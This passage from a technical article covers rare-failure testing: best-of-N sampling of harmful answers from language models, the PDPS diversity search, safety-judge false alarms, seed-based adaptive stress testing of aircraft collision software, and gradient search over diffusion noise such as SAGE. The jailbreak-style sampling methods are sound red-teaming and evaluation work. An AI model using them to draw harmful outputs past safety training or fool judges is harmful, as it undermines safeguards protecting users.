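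Beyer and colleagues found a similar rise with 100 prompts from another test set. At temperature 1 and with no attack, the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 12% after one draw, 31% after ten, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. Beyer and colleagues' figures probably start so much higher than Angell and colleagues' because the prompts were different and because they counted any score above 0.5 as harmful, rather than requiring 0.75. Two models with extra safety training reached only 13% and 9% after 1,000 draws. The ranking of models also changed with the number of draws in this study. Under one type of attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama-3.1-8B after one draw (25% against 32%) but less safe after 50 (73% against 65%).

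### Why the average follows a power law

For a single input, the chance of still having no failure after N draws is (1 − μ)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With μ = 0.001, it is 5% after 3,000 draws and 0.25% after 6,000. The average of this chance over many inputs often shrinks far more slowly, following a power law proportional to N^(−b) for some constant b. If b is 0.3, it takes ten times as many draws to halve the share of inputs that haven't failed yet.

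Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. The easy inputs fail early and drop out. After N draws, the survivors are mostly inputs with μ below about 1/N, so the average depends on how many of those there are. In the simplest case, the inputs' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average share of survivors is

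$$\int_0^1 (1-\mu)^N \, d\mu = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

Every input in this mixture follows an exponential, but their average is a power law with b = 1. More generally, if the density of inputs near μ = 0 behaves like Cμ^(b−1), then for large N the share of survivors is approximately

$$C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average can arise only from this kind of pile-up near zero.

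They checked the explanation on existing data for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Each problem or prompt followed an exponential, while most of the averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average improved faster than any power law. Within their budget, attackers had broken it on every prompt, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average down. In the data on harmful prompts, each attempt also altered the prompt slightly, a procedure that jailbreak researchers also call best-of-N. Those success rates are therefore averages over many variants of a prompt, not values of μ for a fixed input.

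In Beyer and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in draws from Llama-3.1-8B added 15 to 25 percentage points, which is also what you'd expect if the prompts' failure probabilities were spread over several powers of ten.

On a finite test set, the power law eventually ends because only the most resistant input is left, and the average then follows that input's exponential. If some inputs cannot fail, the curve flattens before it reaches 100%. The average curve also doesn't predict how a particular input will behave, since the tester doesn't know whether that input fails easily or resists failure.

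### Keeping a varied set instead of the worst

Most of the 10,000 answers to a harmful request are near-identical refusals. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) presents Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which saves computation by dropping most answers before they are finished. In the version that ends with 16 answers, the model writes the first 64 tokens of 1,024 answers. PDPS keeps 256 of these and extends each by 64 tokens, keeps 64 of those and extends each by 128 tokens, then keeps 16 and extends each by up to 256 tokens.

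At each cut, the program looks for a set of partial answers that scores well on

$$\text{average quality} + \lambda \times \text{average distance between pairs}.$$

Quality is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which penalises gibberish. To compute the distance, the program averages the model's internal activations over each partial answer and measures the angle between the two averages. The weight λ was 64 in the main experiments. The expression has no term for harm, so the method relies on harmful answers being unlike refusals, in which case a varied set will probably include some.

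Hajra and colleagues tested PDPS on four models and four sets of harmful prompts. With 16 finished answers per prompt, PDPS found at least one harmful answer for 83% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for independent sampling. With 64 finished answers, the figures were 96% and 70%. The 16-answer comparison favors PDPS because PDPS used far more computing. If every answer runs to the full 512 tokens, PDPS generates about 94,000 tokens per prompt, enough for 184 independent answers. The comparison is fair only if the main constraint is how many answers someone has to read.

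A better test compares PDPS with generating all 1,024 answers in full. Both this approach and the 64-answer version of PDPS found a harmful answer for about 96% of prompts, but PDPS took 8% to 29% as long. The variety of failures PDPS found also helped with repairs. The team retrained a model on the failures from each method, then attacked it with 64 independent draws per prompt. The attacks succeeded on 36% of prompts when the training failures came from independent sampling, and on 24% when they came from PDPS.

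PDPS does not estimate μ. It keeps the 16 survivors because they differ from one another, so 50% of them could be harmful even when μ is one in a thousand. There is no simple correction, because an answer's chance of survival depends on which other answers are in the pool. Each survivor is still a possible output of the unaltered model, so PDPS can prove that a failure exists.

Searching for variety also requires the model's internal activations, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The authors suggest that a second, open model could supply the distances, but they have not tested this. More importantly, some failures look almost exactly like good answers. Medical advice with one wrong digit in a dose would be very close to the correct version, so a search for variety would not favor keeping it.

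PDPS also cannot reach much further into the tail than its initial pool. On one set of prompts, drawing 1,024 full answers per prompt from the larger Qwen3-32B produced at least one harmful answer for only 56% of prompts. PDPS with 64 answers per prompt found one for 43%, compared with 15% for 64 independent answers.

### When the judge is wrong

Large samples give a judge many chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A tester who stops at the first flag would report a failure for most inputs, even if the model never failed.

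More sampling doesn't improve the odds that a flag is correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about programs that generate code until it passes a test, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out the exact formula. Both were looking for correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for failures. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge detects and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If you draw N rollouts and pick one of the flagged ones at random, the probability that you end up with a real failure is

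$$\frac{\mu t}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right), \qquad q = \mu t + f(1-\mu).$$

As N grows, this rises to a ceiling of μt/q, the judge's precision. With μ = 10⁻⁵, t = 0.9 and f = 10⁻⁴, the ceiling is 8%.

Picking the output with the highest score instead of a random flagged output may help or hurt. Iyengar showed that at large N the result depends only on the judge's precision at the very top of its scale. Best-of-N works well if most outputs scored there are real failures, but it mainly finds the judge's mistakes if most are odd, harmless text.

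Precision also varies between inputs. A given judge's flags are less trustworthy on inputs that rarely fail, which are also the inputs that take many draws to produce a flag. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) measured this with mathematics problems and an automatic checker. On problems where a pass took relatively few attempts, human experts found that 28% of the passing answers were wrong. The figure rose to 35% and then 49% on problems that took more attempts.

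Safety judges make enough mistakes to affect the results of best-of-N search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of them. They would do better on a sample that included ordinary refusals, which any judge gets right, but a large best-of-N search produces flagged answers. In one comparison of attacks, the version of best-of-N that also alters the prompt had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

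Beyer and colleagues reached a milder conclusion using the same judge. Two people graded 400 of the answers it flagged. About 59% of the flags on single greedy answers were correct, as were about 54% of those that were the only flag in a larger batch. Even after correction for these errors, repeated sampling found far more failures than single answers did, mainly because most successful batches contained several flagged answers. If four flags each have a 54% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is about 96%. The true figure is probably lower, because errors on the same input are probably not independent.

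Angell and colleagues also used a StrongREJECT judge, with a stricter cut-off, and acknowledge that its errors could affect their results. Their data give a rough upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate. If every flag on Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, and false alarms were equally likely on every request, the result of 17.9% over 10,000 draws would imply a rate of about two in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies between models, so the limit may not apply to other models. The results are most doubtful for requests with a single flag in 10,000 answers.

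Adding more automatic judges helps little because judges tend to be fooled by the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. If an answer has an 80% chance of fooling each judge, a majority of five judges will be fooled 94% of the time. If judges' errors were independent, three judges that each wrongly flag 10% of harmless answers would flag only 2.8% of them by majority vote. A vote raises the precision ceiling only if it cuts false alarms by a larger factor than it cuts correct detections.

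Human checking works much better, because people need to read only the flagged answers. In the earlier example, with μ = 10⁻⁵, about 333,000 rollouts would give a 95% chance of at least one real failure among the flags. The judge would flag about 36 answers, three of them real failures, and one person could read them all in an afternoon. But a reader who wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms would add between one and two false failures on average to the three real ones, so a second reader is worthwhile.

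A sensible re-checking procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, test the judge on known failures and set its cut-off low enough to miss very few of them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) recommends this approach for screening scientific solutions, where rejecting a rare good one costs more than reading some bad ones.
2. Draw all N rollouts, even if the judge flags one early, and save every flagged rollout with its settings and seed.
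3. Have two people read each flagged output separately, without seeing its score, and ask a third to settle disagreements. If there are too many to read, take a random sample.
4. To estimate μ, divide the number of confirmed failures by N and then by the judge's detection rate. If people read only a sample of the flags, scale the count up first.
5. If you picked this input because it did worst in the batch, estimate μ again from new rollouts, since luck probably helped to put it at the top.

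It is possible to skip the reading and correct the raw flag rate with arithmetic. If the judge flags a share r of all outputs, then

$$\mu = \frac{r - f}{t - f}.$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this formula for correcting human labels, and it applies equally to an automatic judge. It works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose a judge flags five answers in 10,000 and detects 90% of failures. The corrected failure rate μ is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ if the false-alarm rate f is 10⁻⁴, but only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ if f is 4 × 10⁻⁴. Measuring such a small f to within 10% would take about 100 false alarms, and therefore hundreds of thousands of answers already known to be harmless.

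Neither method deals with failures that the judge never flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers hardly helps, because finding no failures in 300 of them would show only that the failure rate among them is below about 1%. If a model fails in a way unlike any known example, a tester could draw a billion rollouts, a thousand of them containing the failure, and still report none.

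## Searching over random seeds

Best-of-N sampling draws each rollout independently, so a near failure on rollout 5,000 doesn't make rollout 5,001 any more likely to fail. Trying the seeds next to the one that produced the near failure doesn't help either.

### From a seed to a stream of choices

A pseudorandom generator stores a block of numbers called its internal state, and the seed determines the initial state. The generator computes each random number from the current state, then updates the state by a fixed rule. To draw a token, the program compares a random number between 0 and 1 with the model's probabilities. In the textbook example, where "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, a number below 0.44 gives "all", a number from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", and a higher number gives one of the less likely words.

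Python uses a popular generator, the Mersenne Twister. With seeds 1, 2 and 3, its first numbers are about 0.134, 0.956 and 0.238, so seeds 1 and 3 would start with "all" and seed 2 with a less likely word. Generators scramble their seeds on purpose, so that neighbouring seeds don't give similar streams and people can use seeds 1 to 1,000 for a thousand independent runs.

As a result, the score varies randomly from one seed to the next, and a search has no gradient to follow. Trying whole-run seeds one by one is essentially random sampling, and a 95% chance of finding the failure still takes about 3/μ rollouts. The only difference is that a list of seeds has no repeats, which matters only after the tester has tried a large share of them. With latent noise, by contrast, a small change in the noise usually makes a small change in the output.

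### The limit of a 32-bit seed

Many programs accept only 32-bit seeds, so there are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible seeds. If a program resets its generator with such a seed before every rollout, it can produce at most 4.3 billion different rollouts per input, however large the output tree is. A failure with μ = 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur on about four of the seeds, and there is a 1.4% chance that it occurs on none. With μ = 10⁻¹⁰, that chance rises to 65%. A tester could then run every seed and never see the failure, while a service that seeds its model differently would eventually produce it.

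The first output of the Mersenne Twister can be any of 2³² integers, so with 2³² seeds each integer should come up first on one seed on average. *C++ Seeding Surprises* (O'Neill, 2015) reports that with one common way of seeding the generator, 7 and 13 never come up first, 0 comes up first on two seeds, and two other integers come up first on twelve seeds each. Chance would produce counts like these, but they also depend on the seeding method. *Underseeding mt19937; introducing xoshiro256ss* (2021) reports that if the program passes the seed directly to the generator, 7 comes up first with some seeds, such as 1080100664.

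A tester can easily fix this by using longer seeds, or by seeding the generator once and drawing all the rollouts from a single stream. In the second case, the tester must save the generator's state at the start of each rollout, because the original seed no longer identifies an individual rollout.

Even a saved seed may not reproduce a failure. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors often vary that order, for example when a server handles a different number of requests at once. If the random number is 0.4399999 and the probability of "all" shifts from 0.4400000 to 0.4399998, the program writes "the" instead, and everything after that word may change. The safe course is to save a language model's text itself and to log every disturbance in a simulator.

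### A fresh seed at every step

If the tester chooses a new seed at every step instead of one for the whole run, they can keep the promising beginning of a rollout and vary only what follows. The simulated car from earlier checks the road six times and misses the obstacle each time with probability 0.1. Suppose it crashes only if all six checks miss, so μ is one in a million. With whole-run seeds, the first crash takes a million runs on average. With a seed for each step, the tester can try seeds for the first check until the sensor misses, which takes ten attempts on average, then keep that seed and move on to the second check. Finding a crash this way takes about 60 checks in all.

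That saving depends on knowing that a missed check is progress toward a crash. If the tester could see only whether the car crashed at the end, they couldn't tell which first seed to keep. In most real systems, the early signs of failure are visible but unreliable, so the search has to learn from experience which beginnings are worth extending.

### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Ritchie Lee of NASA and colleagues, applies this kind of search to prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program whose internal state the team could not read or set, so the search controls only the seeds. At each step it passes a seed to the simulator, which draws the random disturbance, moves the aircraft forward by one second and returns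 the likelihood of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To return to an earlier moment, the search resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it. This works only if all the simulator's randomness comes from the seeds.

At the end of a run, the search adds up a total reward:

$$G = \sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

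Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance at step $t$, $d$ is the miss distance, and $R_E$ is a fixed reward for failure. The first term is the logarithm of the product of these likelihoods, so it favours runs with more likely disturbances. If $R_E$ is large enough, any failure scores higher than any near miss, and the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. Among near misses, the trade-off between likelihood and miss distance depends on the unit of distance. With distances in feet, a run that passes 10 feet closer gets a higher reward unless it is at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely.

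The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of its tree is a sequence of seeds, and each simulated run goes through four stages:

1. The program starts at the beginning of the encounter and follows seeds that are already in the tree. At a node it has visited N times, it draws a new seed if the node has fewer than $kN^\alpha$ seeds so far. Otherwise it picks the existing seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where n is the number of earlier runs that used this seed here, Q is their average reward from this step onwards, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
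2. When the program reaches a sequence that is not in the tree, it adds that sequence as a new node.
3. It finishes the run with random seeds, which is just ordinary simulation from that point.
4. It uses the rewards from the run to update Q for every seed it followed in the tree. It also stores the best complete run separately, since the decisive moments may have come in the random part, which the tree doesn't record.

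The limit $kN^\alpha$ is called progressive widening. With billions of seeds available, a program that never used a seed twice would learn nothing about any of them. In the aircraft tests, k was 0.5 and α was 0.85, so a node could have about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000. The program used the other visits to return to seeds it had already tried.

Keeping a good prefix meant that the search didn't have to reach it by chance again. It didn't reduce the computing time per run, because the simulator had to start from the beginning each time.

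### What the search found

The team first tested encounters between two aircraft. They took 100 starting positions from a statistical model based on radar data, choosing situations likely to become dangerous, and allowed each up to 2,000 simulated runs of up to 50 seconds. Sensors were perfect, and pilots always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The only randomness was in how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A failure was again a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

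The search found a failure for 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft heading for the same point from different directions, it found one for 25 of 100, using 1,000 runs per position. These figures are shares of starting positions, not values of μ. For the remaining positions, a failure may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

The team compared the tree search with random sampling by giving both the same computing time on a laptop. This is fairer than giving them the same number of runs, because maintaining the tree also takes time. The tree search found more failures with more time, whereas random sampling found none with any amount of time they tried. The absence of failures in random sampling doesn't put a very low upper limit on the failure rate. Even if it had completed 2,000 runs for each of the 100 positions, the 3/N rule would still allow an average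 μ of 1.5 in 100,000.

Several of the failures involved maneuvers that real pilots would rarely make, such as suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft just before passing it. The most useful failure came from the tests with three aircraft. The software decides which aircraft climb and which descend by exchanging messages between pairs of aircraft, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then all got the same instruction and approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

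Each failure had a likelihood, which was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one two-aircraft case. This is a probability density for one exact path, so it is useful for ranking failures but can't be compared with μ.

### Comparing two systems

ACAS X was the planned replacement for an older system, TCAS, and the developers wanted to know whether it had introduced new weaknesses. The team ran two copies of the simulator side by side with the same seeds, one for each system. They rewarded the search for failures and smaller miss distances under ACAS X and penalised it for the same outcomes under TCAS, so it looked for encounters that only TCAS handled safely. Both simulators drew the same disturbances until the two systems gave different advice, and after that each continued from its own situation. Engineers could use this differential version to check whether an update to a system has introduced new failures.

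The team searched 2,700 starting positions, with 3,000 runs for each, and kept the ten best runs from each position. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, and they came from 10 starting positions. When the team swapped the systems and looked for failures of TCAS, it found 39 runs from 22 starting positions. TCAS therefore had 39% more runs with failures and more than twice as many starting positions that led to them, but neither count measures how often the systems fail. The paper takes failure rates from ordinary simulations of about six million encounters. In those, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X and 2.18 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS, which makes it 20% lower with ACAS X.

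The individual cases showed a trade-off that an average over six million encounters would not. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS does, which cuts unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

### Ships that choose their own course

The same approach is still in use, though not always with seeds. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested collision avoidance for a ship sailing near two others. Their program controlled the other two ships directly, choosing up to five points for each to steer through. They trained a neural network with a memory of past observations, which could then handle many traffic situations. They chose this over a tree of seed histories because a tree search has to start again for each case.

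Averaged over five training runs, the network caused collisions in 66.8% of the 100 traffic cases it had trained on. Each run took about 5.4 days on 64 processor cores. When the team changed the avoidance system so that the ship turned left instead of right, one trained network's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After more training with both versions, it rose to 55%. A learned search can therefore be reused, but a tester who changes the system and sees fewer failures can't assume that the system has become safer.

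The avoidance system was also fairly easy to make fail, since it could respond to only one ship at a time. The team compared three learning methods with each other but not with ships on random courses, so it is hard to say how much better the search was than random sampling.

### Branching from a saved prefix

Searching a language model doesn't require replaying seeds, because the program can save the text written so far and continue from it any number of times. In the tree search that *GLIDE* (2026) describes, adding a branch means sampling a new token or reasoning step and attaching it to the saved text. The rest of adaptive stress testing also applies to language models. The model's token probabilities supply the likelihood term, and a judge's score can replace the miss distance. A sentence or a tool call is often a more sensible step than a single token, because most single tokens give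 little indication of where an answer is going.

A saved prefix can also give a useful lower bound on μ. The probability of a single complete answer of 1,000 tokens, around 10⁻²¹⁷ in the earlier example, is too small to be a useful bound. If the search instead finds an eight-token opening with probability 10⁻⁶, and 40 out of 100 fresh continuations of it fail, then μ is at least about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Other openings could add a little or a lot to this, and estimating their contribution requires the weighting and splitting methods described later.

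Branching needs more access than random sampling does, and some commercial services don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer. Branching an agent's run is harder still, because the tester must restore the files, accounts and web pages the agent has changed to their state at the branching point. Corso and colleagues list the same requirement for path-planning searches in their survey. Most of these searches need a simulator that can replay a run exactly or start from a chosen state, and some simulators can't easily do either.

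The budgets are usually small too. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for autonomous agents, compared with 2,000 for each encounter in the aircraft tests. With so few rollouts, a search can find a one-in-a-million failure only if the score guides it well from the first few steps.

Other tree searches for failures of language models vary the input instead of the random draws. *ProbeLLM* (2026) builds a tree of test questions and searches more around those the model gets wrong. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive stress testing to search for prompt changes that make a language model planner act with high uncertainty or crash. These searches can find bad inputs, but they don't show what happens when the model gets an ordinary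 input and an unlucky draw.

### When near misses mislead

A search guided by near misses can focus on situations where failure is less likely. Suppose an aircraft encounter can begin in two ways. After the first, the aircraft usually pass 600 feet apart, just outside the limit, but the warning system works well and only one run in a billion fails. After the second, they usually pass 3,000 feet apart, but one run in a thousand fails. A search based on average reward will select the first.

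The bonus for seeds with few trials is meant to prevent this, but it may be far too small. With c = 100, as in the aircraft tests, a seed tried once has a bonus of 100 × √(ln 2,000), or about 276, after 2,000 visits. If distances are in feet, that can't make up a difference of 2,400, so after one ordinary result the search would never return to the second beginning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists this tendency to settle on a local optimum as one of the method's weaknesses. The same problem occurs with text, where scores are less reliable because a half-finished answer full of alarming words may end in a refusal and a bland one may go on to give a wrong dose.

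Some failures have no useful warning signs. For these, Corso and colleagues point to go-explore, which first runs a tree search and then trains a neural network on what the search finds. It has done well on long problems with no intermediate rewards. The original version needs access to the simulator's state, but a later one uses only the history of disturbances.

### When the search keeps finding the same failure

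Even a successful search may find only one kind of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for 25 failures in a simulation of two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25, the first car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to the car. These met the formal definition of a failure but gave no information about how to improve the car.

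This follows from the reward, because once the search has found one failure, it can increase the reward only by finding a more likely one, and the easiest place to look is among small variations of the first. The team added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. With the same number of runs, the search again returned 25 failures. In four of them, the car was responsible for coming too close to a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. Pedestrians were still responsible for the other 15.

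In a separate test with one pedestrian, the team counted a collision only if the car had first broken formal driving rules. With this narrower definition, the search found more relevant cases, including one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping. The definition also changed the failure indicator, and therefore μ, so any later frequency estimate has to use the same definition.

With a language model, the repeats would probably be many rewordings of one bad answer. The distance between two car paths is easy to calculate, but a measure of how much two answers differ may count a rewording as a new failure. Someone still has to read the results and count the distinct failures.

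## Gradient search over latent noise

Unlike neighbouring seeds, neighbouring noise vectors usually give similar rollouts. If the tester can differentiate the model, a single gradient calculation shows which way to change each number in the noise to move the output closer to failure.

### The model as a function of its noise

A tester can rewrite any step-by-step random model so that all the chance comes first. The program draws a vector z of random numbers before the run starts, and everything after that is a fixed calculation:

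$$y = G(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

The notation on the right means that z contains d independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This rewriting, known as reparameterisation, does not change the model's behaviour, so a random z still leads to a failure with probability μ. In a diffusion model, z is the latent noise that the model already uses. In a simulator, z is the list of all the random numbers that determine a run's sensor errors and gusts of wind.

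The search then works as follows:

1. Draw z at random and run the model to get G(z).
2. Compute a surrogate score S that rises as the output gets closer to failure.
3. Work backwards through the surrogate and the model (backpropagation) to get the slope of the score for every number in z.
4. Move z a small step uphill, with a penalty for noise that a random draw would be very unlikely to produce.
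5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and check each output with the failure indicator.
6. Start again from a new random z.

In symbols, each step is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\big[S(G(z)) + \lambda K(z)\big],$$

where η is the step size, K is high for plausible noise and λ sets how much plausibility counts. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, used 50 such steps to make images match their prompts better, then kept the highest-scoring image they had passed on the way. With a score that rewards bad outputs, the same procedure looks for failures.

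### Why the noise must keep its length

The squared length of z is the sum of the squares of its d random coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages d and the length is close to √d. The length varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large d is. In 10,000 dimensions, almost every draw has a length between 98 and 102, so the draws lie in a thin shell of radius 100.

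Few samples land near z = 0, even though the probability density is highest there, because that region contains very little space. The amount of space at distance r grows like r^(d−1), while the density falls like e^(−r²/2), and their product peaks at r = √(d−1).

A penalty based on the density alone would pull the noise towards zero, where random draws never land. Eyring and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the product:

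$$K(z) = (d-1)\ln\lVert z\rVert - \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}.$$

Near its peak, this is almost exactly a constant minus (‖z‖ − √d)². *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty of this form for video models.

Noise of the wrong length can break a model. *LoRN* (2026) describes a test of four robot controllers on ordinary noise scaled up and down. Every controller failed once the noise was far enough from its usual length, and some tolerated only a narrow range of lengths. One existing method for choosing noise, applied to the video noise of a large controller, produced vectors with 0.003 times the usual length, and the robot never completed its task. A search for failures could easily find noise like this, but the resulting failures would never occur in use.

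A noise vector can have the right length and still look nothing like a random draw, for example if it has √d in one position and zeros everywhere else. Seo and colleagues therefore added penalties for correlations between groups of numbers in the vector and for noise that is stronger at some spatial frequencies than at others.

### A failure six standard deviations out

Suppose a model fails whenever its noise lies more than six standard deviations out along one particular direction. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the failure condition is w·z > 6. For a random z, w·z is an ordinary normal number, so

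$$\mu = P\big(\mathcal{N}(0,1) > 6\big) \approx 10^{-9}.$$

As with any one-in-a-billion failure, random sampling needs about three billion rollouts for a 95% chance of a hit.

If the score is w·z, its gradient is w everywhere. A search that starts at a typical draw, with w·z near 0, and takes steps of length 0.5 crosses the boundary after about 12 steps. In 10,000 dimensions, the total distance of about 6 is 6% of the length of z. Two independent random draws are about 141 apart, so the failure is much closer to the starting point than another random draw would be. A tester without gradients could also find it by changing each of the 10,000 numbers slightly and rerunning the model each time, which would take about 120,000 runs for the 12 steps. Backpropagation computes all 10,000 components of the gradient at each step with roughly the compute of a few runs.

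We can calculate μ from the distance of six only because this failure has one flat boundary. If there were a thousand such boundaries, in directions at right angles to one another, μ would be about one in a million, although the nearest failure would still be at distance six. If the failures filled only a small ball at that distance, μ would be practically zero. A search could return a similar hit in all three cases.

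The length penalty does not help with this either. Moving six standard deviations along one direction lengthens z from 100 to about 100.2, well within the normal variation. One video model that Seo and colleagues tested takes 921,600 noise numbers, so its noise has a length of about 960. A search could move that noise 30 standard deviations along one direction and lengthen it by less than 0.5. A random draw lands that far out in a given direction with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷. The penalty keeps strange inputs out of the model, but it does not ensure that a failure is likely enough to matter.

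### Where the search breaks down

A climb ends at whatever failure lies uphill from its starting point. Suppose one failure region begins four standard deviations out and another begins six standard deviations out in a different direction. The nearer region contributes about 32,000 times as much to μ, but if the score rises more steeply towards the farther one, almost every climb will end there. Restarts help only if some starting points lead to the nearer region. If a fraction q of them do, about 3/q restarts give a 95% chance of finding that region.

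Flat scores are another problem. Many judges compute an internal number and convert it to a probability p with a logistic curve. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), so when the judge gives a failure a one-in-a-million chance, the slope is also about one in a million. Using ln p − ln(1 − p) as the score instead makes the slope 1. Similarly, Seo and colleagues asked a video-understanding model whether a given event had happened, and used the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as their score.

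A better score does not help if the model hardly responds to its noise. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) measured this response in π0.5, a large robot controller. A change of length 1 in the noise moved the planned action by only about 0.001 per dimension on average, because the controller turns most noise into the same familiar movement. To get a very different movement, the search has to change the noise a lot, and it ends at noise that the controller would rarely draw.

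Gradients are hard to use over long rollouts because the gradient is a product with one factor for each step. If each step shrinks it by 10%, the gradient falls to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps and to about 10⁻⁴⁶ of that size after 1,000. If each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows by a factor of 117 after 50 steps and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. A huge gradient may be correct but still useless, because it describes the score only for extremely small changes in the noise.

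Researchers have found several ways to avoid calculating gradients back through many model steps. Eyring and colleagues' method, *ReNO*, uses image models that turn noise into an image in a single step. When it was compared with DOODL, an older method that works backwards through 50 steps, on the same kind of score, *ReNO* improved the score four times as much and ran about 100 times faster. Seo and colleagues skipped the model in the backward calculation and used the gradient at the finished video as if it were the gradient at the noise.

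A crude gradient can waste time, but it cannot create a false failure as long as the final run uses the real model. A single-step image model is riskier for a tester because it is a separate network trained to imitate a slower one, so a failure found in it may not exist in the slower model.

### SAGE and the missing cats

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) introduces SAGE, which searches directly for failures of image models. Given a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", it looks for noise that produces an image with no recognisable cat. It starts from a random z and changes each number in z by at most 1 over up to 500 steps. To keep the gradient from vanishing, it adds a shortcut that also feeds the change into a later step of the model, then removes the shortcut for the final image.

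The surrogate combines several image classifiers and an object detector. The team used 20 kinds of object and repeated each experiment 512 times. Their baseline was projected gradient descent, a standard attack on neural networks, run without the shortcut.

| Model and method | Success according to the automatic judge | Success according to people | Successful noise vectors that looked abnormal |
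|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, baseline | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd, baseline | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd, SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |

The last column comes from statistical tests of whether the numbers in z still follow a normal distribution. One of those tests rejects about 5% of ordinary draws, so 12.7% is only moderately high. With the abnormal vectors removed, about 70% of SAGE's searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 3% for the baseline.

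A successful z always gives the same bad image, so rerunning it doesn't help estimate μ. To measure how often the models failed by chance, the team drew fresh noise for five objects that SAGE had identified as weak points. With the simplest prompt, the object was missing from 2.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from version 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE. At 2.7%, about 110 random images give a 95% chance of at least one failure, so a search of up to 500 gradient steps is an inefficient way to find one. SAGE's most useful result here was probably the list of weak objects.

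SAGE can also search for prompts, and the team tested each prompt it found on 100 fresh noise vectors. According to human judges, 59.8% of the prompt searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, and the resulting prompts failed on 67.5% of fresh images. A simpler word-by-word search succeeded 6.4% of the time, and its prompts failed on 29.5% of fresh images. One of SAGE's prompts described a cat fighting fish, and 97% of the images contained no cat, apparently because the model interpreted "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. These prompts are unusual inputs with a high μ, so random sampling quickly finds the failures once someone has the prompt.

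### RADIUM and robots with and without gradients

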